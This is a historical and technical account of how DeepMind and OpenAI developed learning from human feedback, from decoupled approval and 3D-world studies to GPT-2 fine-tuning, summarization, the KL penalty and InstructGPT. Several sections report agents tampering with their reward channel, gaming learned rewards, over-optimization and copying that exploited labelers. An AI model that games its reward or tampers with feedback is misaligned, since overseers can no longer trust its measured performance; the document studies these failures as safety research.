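Their own solution, decoupled approval, makes two changes. First, the agent learns from a judge's approval of individual actions. The judge takes long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step and gains nothing from setting up an opportunity to tamper later. Second, the agent picks two actions independently, carries out one and asks for feedback on the other.

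Suppose the judge gives collecting an apple 1 point and pushing a block 0, but pushing a block adds 10 to whatever rating the agent reads. An ordinary agent sees a 10 for pushing and a 1 for collecting, so it learns to push. Now suppose a decoupled agent takes each action half the time. Whichever action it asks about, it has a 50% chance of pushing a block at that moment, which adds an average of 5 points to the rating. It therefore sees an average of 6 for collecting and 5 for pushing, and learns to collect apples.

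The general argument is short. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the judge's approval of action $k$ in situation $s$, and let $c$ be the amount that tampering adds. Training changes the policy in the direction $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$, which makes $k$ more likely, in proportion to the rating the agent reads. The average change is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)]$$

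The last term splits into two factors because $c$ depends only on the action the agent carries out, which is independent of $k$. The second factor is always zero, since one action can become more likely only if others become less likely. Tampering therefore does not change the average update.

The experiments tested this with policy gradients, the kind of algorithm used in the 2017 system, and with Q-learning, the kind used in the 2018 Atari system.

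| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average real score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval, even without decoupling. Agents that learned from approval tampered mainly when they came across a block on their way to the apples. With policy gradients, decoupling reduced tampering to 6%, the same rate as for the agent that had nothing to gain from tampering.

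These results are weak evidence about human feedback, however. The approval came from a network trained on the true reward, and the agents took about 100 million steps. A human would have to judge the long-term effects of actions the agent never carried out. DeepMind's agenda had been to reward outcomes, partly to spare people this kind of judgment. The proof also assumes that tampering changes all ratings by the same amount, which Uesato and colleagues think is often unrealistic. For example, an action might raise only its own rating.

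### Hypothetical behavior in a 3D world

In January 2022, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues combined much of this work in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. They used ReQueST to generate hypothetical behavior, had people judge it with reward sketches and took one of their tests from REALab. The paper lists both DeepMind and OpenAI as affiliations because Leike had changed employers by then. *Avoiding Unsafe States in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, which announced the study on DeepMind's safety research blog, notes that a self-driving car trained by ordinary online reinforcement learning would have to drive off a cliff to learn not to.

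DeepMind's agent had to eat three apples in an arena, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge. In the other, the agent had to avoid bumping into the blocks that stored the reward.

This time people supplied the recordings for the dynamics model. Twenty contractors each explored the arena for eight hours while trying to stay out of danger, producing about 10 million frames. The simulator trained on these frames could generate coherent video over many steps, including the gate opening. Contractors spent two more shifts, ten hours in total, sketching rewards. The first 500 sketches covered random simulated behavior, and the next 200 covered runs in which the system had sought the highest or lowest predicted reward.

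In the arena without walls, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning. Even in the best case, the ordinary agent fell off more than 900 times before it learned to stay on. All the falls during ReQueST training happened when contractors made mistakes while exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues removed the recordings with accidents and repeated the whole process, the finished agent was about as safe as before, so ReQueST didn't need examples of real accidents.

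Training with ReQueST produced a less capable agent, which ate two of the three apples on average, compared with three for the ordinary agent and one for an agent that moved at random. In the version with blocks, though, the ordinary agent mostly tampered with its reward, and only the ReQueST agents could do the task.

Sketches worked much better than the simple labels of the 2019 version, with which the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the first 500 simulated runs showed an apple being eaten, so the labels contained very few examples of success. Sketches also rewarded the agent for getting closer to an apple.

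But sketches rewarded being near an apple, so the best policy would have been to walk up to one and stay there. Rahtz and colleagues solved this with a handwritten bonus for moments when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, which usually meant that the agent had eaten the apple. The reward model still handled the hard part, estimating the distance to the nearest apple from pixels, but human feedback alone did not fully define the task.

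The method also needs warning signs that a person can see. Someone can mark the area near a cliff edge as dangerous, but a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly. If a future system tampers in a way that people can't recognize, showing them a simulation of it won't help. Rahtz and colleagues suggest recursive reward modeling, debate and iterated amplification as possible ways to deal with tampering of that kind.

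### Following instructions in a simulated house

DeepMind's largest reward modeling study in a simulated world came from its Interactive Agents Team in November 2022. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja et al., 2022) describes agents trained in a 3D environment called the Playhouse. A person used ordinary language to ask an agent questions or give it instructions, such as to put a tissue roll on the bathtub. The agent had first learned by imitating people who played the same role.

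Comparing clips, as in the 2017 system, didn't suit these interactions. If one person asked for a row of yellow fruit and another asked a question about the room, it was hard to say which agent did better. The team instead asked people to watch one recording at a time and mark moments when the agent made progress or a mistake. They collected 5.1 million marks on about 365,000 five-minute episodes, or some 30,000 hours of recordings, whereas a full Atari run had needed about nine hours of labeling.

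The Bradley-Terry formula still applied, but to two moments of the same episode. If the marks between them were positive, the model counted the later moment as better, and if they were negative, it counted the earlier one as better. From these comparisons it learned a utility $U(x_t)$, a number for how well the interaction had gone up to time $t$. The agent's reward at each step was the change in this number:

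$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

Over an episode, these rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial utility. If utility falls when the agent undoes its progress, the agent can't gain extra reward by repeatedly approaching a goal and backing away, as the Atari agents could.

The agents trained on recorded instructions, which the system replayed step by step while the agents acted freely. This gave them much more practice than live sessions would have, but the person in the recording couldn't respond to what the agents did or answer their questions.

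In live tests with people, the final agent succeeded in 89% of interactions. Abramson and colleagues give this as 93% of the human success rate in one place and 92% in another, so people succeeded about 96% of the time. The agent did significantly better than one trained only by imitation, and in recorded test scenarios it also beat an imitation agent more than twice its size.

The team also trained agents on handwritten rewards for six simple tasks, such as lifting or counting objects. These agents did well on those tasks but poorly on the requests people actually made. This supports the agenda's basic argument for learned rewards, because a programmer can write code to check whether one object is next to another but can't anticipate every request.

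A second round of feedback also helped. The team collected new judgments of the improved agent on the tower-building task, updated the reward model and trained again, after which the agent scored better than people did. The gains were smaller for answering questions than for moving objects. Abramson and colleagues warn that a reward model built this way is useful only for behavior close to the current policy's. They also expect it to have trouble with long-term goals, since an agent may avoid a necessary step if people often mark that step as a mistake.

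### Language models from 2021

DeepMind had already trained language models with human feedback by the time the Playhouse study came out. Its safety researchers had made the case for working on such systems in March 2021 in *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), which examined how an AI system that only produces text could go wrong, for example by deceiving or manipulating people. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on debate at OpenAI, was a co-author.

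The paper contained no experiments. Kenton and colleagues observed that most earlier alignment work had assumed an agent that acts on a person's behalf, often in the physical world. They also noted that researchers had tested debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling only in toy domains. They argued that language models deserved attention because they were improving quickly, seemed easier to control than physical agents, and might be able to explain themselves.

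Later in 2021, DeepMind introduced its own large language model, Gopher, with 280 billion parameters. In March 2022, more than three years after the agenda, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) applied reward modeling to Gopher. The resulting system, GopherCite, answers a question and supports the answer with an exact quote from a web page or other document, so that a judge can check the answer more easily. Contractors compared pairs of answers, and the reward model learned from their choices much as in 2017.

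People rated 80% of GopherCite's answers to a set of factual questions as plausible and supported by the quotes they cited, and 67% of its answers to questions that called for an explanation. When the system skipped the third of questions it was least sure about, these figures rose to 90% and 80%. Menick and colleagues caution that a quote can support a false claim.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., September 2022) presented Sparrow, a chatbot based on DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. People chose the best of several replies and, in separate conversations, tried to make the chatbot break one of 23 rules, such as not making threats. DeepMind then trained Sparrow using reward models that predicted which replies people would prefer and whether a reply broke a rule. The evidence Sparrow gave supported its answers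 to factual questions 78% of the time, and people who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

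## How did OpenAI move preference learning onto language models?

OpenAI's researchers first tried to train a language model with human feedback almost five years before DeepMind published GopherCite. Christiano later recalled that he had intended language models to be the next step after the 2017 joint project. He planned to finish a version in the first half of 2018 and to build a first prototype of iterated amplification with language models around the end of that year. He later estimated that both timelines were about 2.5 times too optimistic.

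OpenAI first tried preference learning on language models in mid-2017, with help from Alec Radford, later the first author of its GPT-2 paper. The prototype used LSTMs, neural networks that read text in order and keep a running memory of it. The transformer, the design behind the GPT models, wasn't available yet. The prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up.

Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time. He wanted to start with human feedback and then go beyond it with debate. He and Christiano both considered language models the most important place to study the method, but Christiano recalls that Irving had more conviction about it. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to fine-tune language models, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. The team had to build a lot of infrastructure because other researchers were still developing GPT-2.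 *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, September 2019) presented the team's first results.

### Why language?

While the work was under way, Irving explained his reasons in a March 2019 interview, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). He called natural language "the most important domain" because people use it to discuss abstract concepts, especially subtle moral ones. His team's machine learning experiments with debate had so far used images, which were easier. In one experiment, two agents took turns revealing single pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Because the agents could only reveal pixels, they could not argue about questions such as what a company ought to do.

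OpenAI announced the first results in *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), which called language "a key ingredient in making reinforcement learning practical and safe". Its stated motivation was to bring safety techniques closer to the general task of "machines talking to humans". Debate and iterated amplification both depend on such conversations because they deal with the reasoning behind people's preferences. The announcement also gave a more immediate reason, that a reward learned from people's judgments of text can include criteria like "don't lie".

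Ziegler and colleagues also argued that imitation limits a model's capability, because a model that only imitates human text never gets corrected for the mistakes it makes when it writes on its own. Reinforcement learning can correct them, but it needs a reward, and the automatic scores for text were poor. The usual score for summaries, ROUGE, measures how much wording a summary shares with one written by a person, and earlier researchers had found that training a model to maximize it could make the summaries worse. It is hard even to define the goal of a conversation without the person taking part.

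In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022), Irving, who had by then moved to DeepMind, gave a further argument. He expected that aligning a strong system would require language whatever the system's task was, so researchers who chose robotics as their test case would have to deal with both robotics and language instead of language alone. He also recalled that he, Christiano and Dario Amodei had been studying safety algorithms through thought experiments and small mathematical models, and had to try the algorithms in real language to learn more. Irving gave this account after the approach had succeeded, but it agrees with what he said in early 2019.

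Ziegler and colleagues began with basic preference learning, on tasks that a person could judge by reading a few sentences. They didn't test debate or amplification in this first project because they thought language models were unlikely to be ready for those methods in full.

### What changes when the behavior is text

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the text so far. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is a reply made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the original model $\rho$ gives the whole reply the probability

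$$\rho(y\mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \rho(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

This already makes the model a policy. The text so far takes the place of the Atari screen, and the next token replaces the joystick action. An episode ends when the reply is complete. The reward model takes the prompt and the complete reply and outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. In Atari, the reward model gave a reward at every step, but here no token gets its own reward for quality, so the reinforcement learning algorithm has to estimate which tokens led to a good reply. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update changes the policy.

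Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose the best of four replies, because reading the prompt takes time and a choice among four makes better use of it. The reward model gives reply $b$ the following probability of being the labeler's choice:

$$\hat P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

With two replies, this is the Bradley-Terry formula used in 2017. In an earlier version of the project, labelers gave ratings from 1 to 10. Two good labelers often used the scale differently, and their ratings drifted as the model's writing changed. When most ratings were 7s and 8s, careless labelers could also pass the quality checks with simple strategies.

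The largest change was that Ziegler and colleagues started both networks from GPT-2, which had already learned English from a huge collection of web pages. The policy was a copy of GPT-2, and the reward model was another copy with a new final layer that produced a number instead of a next token. The labels then only had to teach the reward model which qualities people wanted, among those it could already represent, whereas the Atari reward model had to learn to recognize ships and ladders from a few thousand labels.

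OpenAI also tried using one network as both the policy and the reward model, hoping this would help the reward model keep up with the policy. It didn't work, just as sharing weights hadn't worked in Atari. The policy trained on two million replies and the reward model on at most 60,000 labels, so a shared network had to go over the labels many times to do both jobs well, which made it overfit them.

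### The KL penalty

Reinforcement learning can destroy the fluency of the language model it starts from. Ziegler and colleagues showed this with a synthetic oracle, a program trained on Amazon reviews to classify text as positive or negative. A model trained only to maximize this program's score wrote "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily" in reply to every prompt in the published samples. The program rated such text as 99.97% positive.

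To prevent this, the team subtracted a penalty from the reward for moving away from the original model. They took the idea from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it for generating music and for dialogue. If $\pi$ is the policy in training, the full reward for a reply is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

The logarithm is zero if both models are equally likely to write the reply, and positive if the new model is more likely to write it. Its average over the new model's replies is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is given here in units called nats. The number $\beta$ sets the penalty for each nat.

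Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies. The original model writes a dull one 90% of the time and a cheerful one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. Without a penalty, the best policy would always write the cheerful reply. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy writes it 45% of the time. The cheerful reply's reward after the penalty is then $1 - 0.5\ln(0.45/0.10)$, or about 0.25. The dull reply is now less likely than it was under the original model, so its penalty is negative and its total is $0 - 0.5\ln(0.55/0.90)$, also about 0.25. Because the two totals are equal, making the cheerful reply more likely would not improve the policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy would write the cheerful reply more than 99.9% of the time.

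In general, the best policy multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x) \propto \rho(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Gibberish has almost no probability under the original model, so it would need an enormous reward to become likely.

The penalty also keeps the policy's replies similar to those the reward model learned from, where its predictions are most reliable, and discourages the policy from giving the same reply every time. In the style tasks, the penalty was part of the goal. Labelers judged only whether a text was cheerful or descriptive, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text close to what GPT-2 would write, and therefore coherent and on topic.

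The formula for the best policy later led to another training method. Solving it for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log(\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x)/\rho(y\mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when a person compares two replies to the same prompt, so the comparisons can train the policy directly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) does this without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In the paper's experiments, the method matched or improved on PPO's replies in summarization and short dialogues and was much simpler to run.

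### Cheerful stories from 5,000 labels

Ziegler and colleagues used the version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In the first two tasks, the model continued an excerpt from a novel by about a sentence. Labelers hired through Scale AI picked the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other.

With 5,000 labels per task, people preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Collecting 20,000 labels brought no clear improvement, and neither did collecting labels during training instead of beforehand. In the cheerfulness task, people also preferred the model trained on human labels 77% of the time to one trained on the Amazon review program, which was a worse guide to what people meant by a happy story.

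A one-sentence reply gives a policy little room to go wrong, and the reward model may have needed to learn very little. Ziegler and colleagues point out that earlier language models had already learned to recognize positive text from very few labeled examples.

### Summaries that copied

The other two tasks were to summarize Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Irving told Filan that the team had chosen summarization because it seemed "closed", meaning that a judge would need only the article and the summary. He later decided this was wrong, because a good summary may explain jargon or convert a currency using facts that aren't in the article.

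Summaries needed far more feedback. The main models each used 60,000 labels, collected online, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. The table shows how often people preferred the fine-tuned model to several alternatives.

| Fine-tuned model compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
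| The human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

A model of this size shouldn't beat human writers 96% of the time, and the last row helps to explain how it did. The model had learned to copy, taking 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries straight from the text. It did choose what to copy. For example, 28% of its Reddit summaries began with the first three words of the post, but only 0.2% did when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "okay". The original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, though, so this doesn't show that the reward model had learned anything beyond a preference for copying.

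Copying had the advantage of accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries per model for each kind of text. The copying model's summaries were accurate for 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, compared with 8 and 19 for the model that imitated human-written summaries. The imitating model paraphrased, but it often swapped names or combined sentences in ways that made the result false.

The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, so copying was an easy way for the model to satisfy them. That doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries, which the researchers thought were accurate and conveyed the overall message better. OpenAI suspected that labelers were saving time with the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". When choosing the best of four summaries, researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the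 time but with the labelers less than half the time. Guessing would give 25% agreement. As with the robot hand in 2017, the problem was in the judges' preferences, which the reward model had learned.

For news, the labelers were partly right. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, examined 20 articles for which labelers had strongly preferred the first three sentences. In 13, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. These summaries were highlights from the news sites, often written for someone who had already read the headline.

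Online feedback had made careless labeling harder to catch. Labels had to come back within about half an hour, and by the time Scale AI identified a poor labeler, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. The system was also hard to debug, because a fault in labeling, reward modeling or reinforcement learning would break the whole run. Yet about two thirds of the time, people preferred summaries from models trained with online feedback to summaries from models trained on labels collected beforehand. Ziegler and colleagues still decided to work in batches from then on. They would collect many labels, train a reward model, freeze it while the policy trained, then collect labels on the new policy's output.

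### The night the sign flipped

In a well-known accident during the project, a bug introduced while reorganizing the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the model was trained to produce whatever people liked least. The bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the two errors together left the penalty working as intended. The model therefore kept writing natural English instead of the nonsense that a reversed reward would normally produce.

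The instructions for the cheerfulness task told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The model quickly learned to write only such text, even when the story's opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to stop training, similar to the cord that lets any worker in a Toyota factory stop the production line.

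In this case, the KL penalty worked as intended and made the outcome worse. It keeps a model's output close to ordinary text, which includes plenty that nobody would want, so whether the result is good still depends on the reward.

### Better labels and larger models

Irving left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. In September 2020, Stiennon and colleagues published *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's second attempt at summarizing Reddit posts, using GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They trained a first model on human-written summaries, had people compare summaries, trained a reward model on those comparisons, and fine-tuned the first model with reinforcement learning. These steps became the standard recipe. The policy now started from a model that could already summarize, and the KL penalty measured how far the policy had moved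 from that model.

Much of the effort went into the labelers. They trained on examples that the researchers had already judged, and they could ask questions in a shared chat room, during office hours or on video calls. Before seeing a post, they wrote down what they understood from each summary alone, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post might overlook. They then compared two summaries on a nine-point scale of confidence. The researchers kept checking how often they agreed with each labeler and dismissed those who did worst. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. (Guessing would give 50% here, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019.)

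The finished dataset had 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to those written by the Reddit users 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with feedback did better than both. Labelers gave 45% of its summaries a perfect 7 out of 7, compared with 23% of the human-written ones. It also summarized news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, though it had never trained on any.

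Some of the improvement came from length. Both models had learned to write longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. After correcting for length, Stiennon and colleagues still found that people preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. The reward model was also biased toward length. When a labeler improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. The reward model was much better at detecting errors of meaning. When someone swapped the roles of the people in a human-written summary, it scored the correct version higher 97% of the time.

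The study can't show that comparisons are a better use of labelers' time than demonstrations. Labelers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons. A fair test would have had them put the same effort into writing excellent summaries for a model to imitate, which Stiennon and colleagues say they couldn't afford. The summaries they did use came from Reddit users, who had no reason to take much care. Training the larger model with reinforcement learning also took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days.

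### Too much of a good reward

Because the work was done in batches, each policy trained on a frozen reward model, a setup that had led to reward hacking in Atari. To test how far they could optimize against such a model, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies on an earlier version of their reward model, each with a different value of $\beta$, and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

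Light training improved the summaries. As the policies moved further from the starting model, the reward model predicted that people would like the summaries increasingly well, but people's actual preference fell behind the prediction and then declined. Eventually, higher scores from the reward model corresponded to summaries that people judged to be worse. Researchers call this over-optimization, and later studies measured how it depends on the size of the reward model.

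Small changes in the penalty had large effects on how far a policy moved. In runs with this reward model, lowering $\beta$ from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the KL divergence from 3.8 to 19 nats. The highest divergence among runs with published samples was 250 nats. The final models used a $\beta$ of 0.05, and the smaller one ended at 18 nats and the larger one at 14.

The penalty can keep a policy away from the region where the reward model fails, but neither the penalty nor the reward model can show where that region begins. The reward model's predictions keep rising as the summaries get worse, so the researchers had to ask people to judge new summaries. Optimizing summaries for ROUGE led to the same decline, but sooner and from a much lower peak, so the learned reward was still the better target.

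### From summaries to a product

By Christiano's account, the 2020 result seemed ready for production, and some of the team began applying it there, eventually under Ryan Lowe. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Leike took over the original team. The production work led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow written instructions, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions through OpenAI's developer interface, and only about 4% of these were requests for summaries. Forty contractors wrote demonstrations for part of a set of about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's replies to prompts from a set of about 33,000. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85%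 of the time, and even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full GPT-3. On tasks that required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It still sometimes ignored instructions, invented facts or accepted a question's false premise. Ouyang and colleagues also caution that the training aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than with human values in general.

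## Why did DeepMind stay with games and control tasks for longer?

From 2018 to early 2022, DeepMind's safety researchers mostly tested reward modeling on agents in games and simulated worlds, while a team at OpenAI tested it on text. The 2018 agenda and Leike's 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute give reasons for studying agents, but neither mentions a decision to avoid working on language, so any explanation has to rely partly on inferences from dates and job changes.

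### Two alignment teams

The contrast is between the two labs' alignment teams, not the labs as a whole. In the talk slides *Safety at OpenAI*, Irving (2019) listed robotics and the multiplayer video game Dota 2 as OpenAI's "hero tasks", hard problems that researchers take on to learn from the attempt. Natural language came lower on the list, as a "key capability" alongside reasoning tasks such as proving theorems.

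OpenAI's safety work was mixed too, and it included control tasks when they suited the problem. Irving's slides divide the work into four subteams. According to his biography at LawZero, he led Reflection, which studied how AI systems could learn what people want by asking them questions. Another subteam, Robustness, covered safe exploration, which means letting an agent try things out without causing a disaster. In 2019 OpenAI released a set of environments for studying this, where agents had to learn under constraints.

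At DeepMind, Leike led one of three subteams working on technical safety for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of what people can. His subteam worked on reward modeling. The other two studied what incentives agents have and how trained agents make decisions.

DeepMind's researchers also worked with language, in the form of instructions. In June 2018, Bahdanau, Hill, Leike and colleagues published *Learning to follow language instructions with adversarial reward induction*, in which a reward model learned the meaning of instructions from examples of goal states. Leike and colleagues cite it as evidence that agents can learn from a learned reward without gaming it, at least in gridworlds (simple environments made of squares). They also cite it for the point that when changed surroundings make a policy useless, further training can sometimes restore it if the reward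 model still works. By December 2019, Leike's team was training agents to follow instructions in 3D worlds.

The two teams therefore used language differently. DeepMind used it to tell an agent what to do in some environment and had people judge the agent's actions, while OpenAI had people judge the text its models wrote.

The teams also had people in common. Geoffrey Irving co-wrote the 2018 Atari paper (ML Anthology, *Irving, Geoffrey*) in the same year that he started OpenAI's language team. In a March 2018 interview, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike said he wanted the two laboratories to work together more closely. There is no sign that either team thought the other's choice was a mistake.

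### Agents that act in the world

The best-documented explanation is that DeepMind's team wanted to align agents. In a December 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Leike agreed that recursive reward modeling had a lot in common with the proposals from OpenAI and Ought, a research organization that studied how to break hard questions into easier ones. He said one of the big differences was that his team wanted to train agents that "do stuff in the world", while much of the discussion at OpenAI and Ought centered on answering questions and fine-tuning language models.

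Leike's reason was that he expected people to build agents regardless of what safety researchers did, so a method that worked only for question answering would not cover many of the systems that needed aligning. He argued that most useful work consists of a series of decisions. For example, someone who looks something up and then writes an email decides which websites to visit, which links to click and which characters to type. He thought that doing most of what people can do with a mouse and keyboard was a clearly defined reinforcement learning problem, except that nobody had a reward function for it.

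He already held this view in the 2018 interview. He said the long-term aim was an agent, such as a household robot, that its owner could teach through simple feedback without knowing anything about reinforcement learning.

Irving's slides show the same division from OpenAI's side. He said he would stick to question answering but would discuss autonomous agents if anyone was interested. He credited recursive reward modeling to DeepMind and planned to skip it unless people were curious. Both accounts date from the same year, before GPT-3 showed how capable language models could become, so its results couldn't have influenced either one.

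Studying the agenda's safety problems also required agents. Researchers can test whether a system interferes with its off switch or damages its surroundings only if the system can act, and a model that wrote summaries in 2019 could do very little. Asked which safety experiment he would most like to see within five years, Leike described an agent that learns to predict its environment, learns a reward model from human feedback and plans with both. His team could then test it on off switches, side effects and reward tampering. ReQueST, published the same month, was an early version of such an agent, and DeepMind's 3D study of January 2022 developed it further.

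Leike also had little reason to change course. He said he was surprised how far reward modeling had scaled, and that it had worked on every problem his team had tried, including the 3D tasks, which were much harder than Atari.

But an interest in agents doesn't rule out language models. Typing an email is a series of actions, as Leike said, and a language model that picks one token after another is also a policy. An agent that uses a computer also has to read what is on the screen. The focus on agents explains why DeepMind's team didn't choose question answering, but not why it started with agents that learned to act in simulated worlds instead of language models already trained on text.

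### Where they expected advanced AI to come from

That choice makes more sense given Leike's view of how to do safety research. In 2019 he said that alignment researchers should be part of the project that builds AGI. He expected alignment to come from the overall training procedure, so he thought safety researchers had to understand the technology in detail. He didn't think developers could add safety at a late stage, or that theorists could make everything go well with one change to an algorithm.

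At DeepMind, that technology was deep reinforcement learning. Describing the lab's projects in the 2018 interview, Leike mentioned AlphaGo, which had dominated the previous year, and the strategy game StarCraft, which many people were excited about. DeepMind had just released software that let outside researchers work on StarCraft too.

Leike had also trained in reinforcement learning. He wrote his doctoral thesis under Marcus Hutter on AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learning agent. AIXI predicts what will happen by considering every computer program that could be generating its observations, then searches all possible sequences of actions for the best one. No real computer could run AIXI, but Leike had chosen theory because in 2012 nobody knew how AGI might be built. Then DeepMind published its work on DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games, and AlphaGo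 beat Lee Sedol. He concluded that deep reinforcement learning was promising and that safety researchers should work on it.

He knew this was a bet. When asked how likely deep reinforcement learning was to lead to AGI, he said he didn't think anyone really knew. He thought safety researchers should be cautious and plan for the possibility.

Leike later confirmed that he had expected language to matter less than it did. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled that a few years earlier, researchers seemed likely to reach AGI by training agents in something like Universe, a collection of games and other environments. Such agents might have become very smart without a deep understanding of language or of what people care about. He made the same point in a December 2022 blog post, which Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism* partly preserves. He made both statements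 after moving to OpenAI and seeing language models succeed, so he may have remembered the old view as more settled than it was, but his recollection agrees with his statements from 2018 and 2019.

Universe, his example, was an OpenAI project released in 2016. If researchers at both laboratories expected AGI to come from agents trained in games, that expectation can explain why DeepMind's team stayed with games but not why OpenAI's team left.

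At least one of DeepMind's leaders shared the expectation. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, co-wrote the 2018 agenda, which ends by calling deep reinforcement learning "a particularly promising technique for solving real-world problems", on the grounds that most such problems can be stated in terms of reinforcement learning. Legg had also written a 2007 paper with Hutter, which the agenda cites when it describes agents that outperform people in many kinds of tasks.

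DeepMind's choice of experiments is weak evidence that its leaders thought language had to be grounded, meaning that a system can understand words only by connecting them to things it perceives and does. That belief would be a stronger explanation for staying with games and control tasks, and the instruction-following agents fit it, since they learned what words meant by acting in a world. But the agenda gives a simpler reason for using instructions: they let people specify many different goals in a natural way. It also proposes learning from existing prose, which needs no environment.

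### Debate and amplification need words

OpenAI's team probably left games because the methods it wanted to test, debate and amplification, consist almost entirely of conversation. In Irving's slides, a debate lasts 20 to 100 sentences, and in amplification, a person judges an agent's answer by asking the agent smaller questions.

Their main advocates worked at OpenAI, and Irving told Filan on the podcast AXRP that they had to try these algorithms in language.

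Irving's team was so committed to language that it ran experiments without any AI. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he described hiring Beth Barnes at OpenAI to study debates between people. An honest debater and a dishonest one argued about a physics problem in front of a judge who didn't know the answer. Barnes found several ways for the dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to prevent all but one. The dishonest debater could still make an argument so long and complicated that neither side knew where the mistake was. If the honest debater said there must be a mistake somewhere, the other could reply that a capable opponent would have found it.

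Researchers couldn't have discovered this in Atari games, because it depends on how people argue and how judges respond. According to Irving's slides, OpenAI was trying to hire social scientists for such work. When language models weren't good enough to debate, the team kept the debates in natural language and used people in place of the models. This is strong evidence that the method determined the choice of domain.

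Recursive reward modeling gave DeepMind less reason to turn to language models. The user only has to evaluate outcomes, and a person can watch some outcomes on video. Leike said in 2019 that work on the method revolved around two questions: how well reward modeling works without helpers, and how errors accumulate when helpers are added. His team was mostly studying the first, since the full method can't work if a single step fails. Games and simulated worlds were suitable for studying that question.

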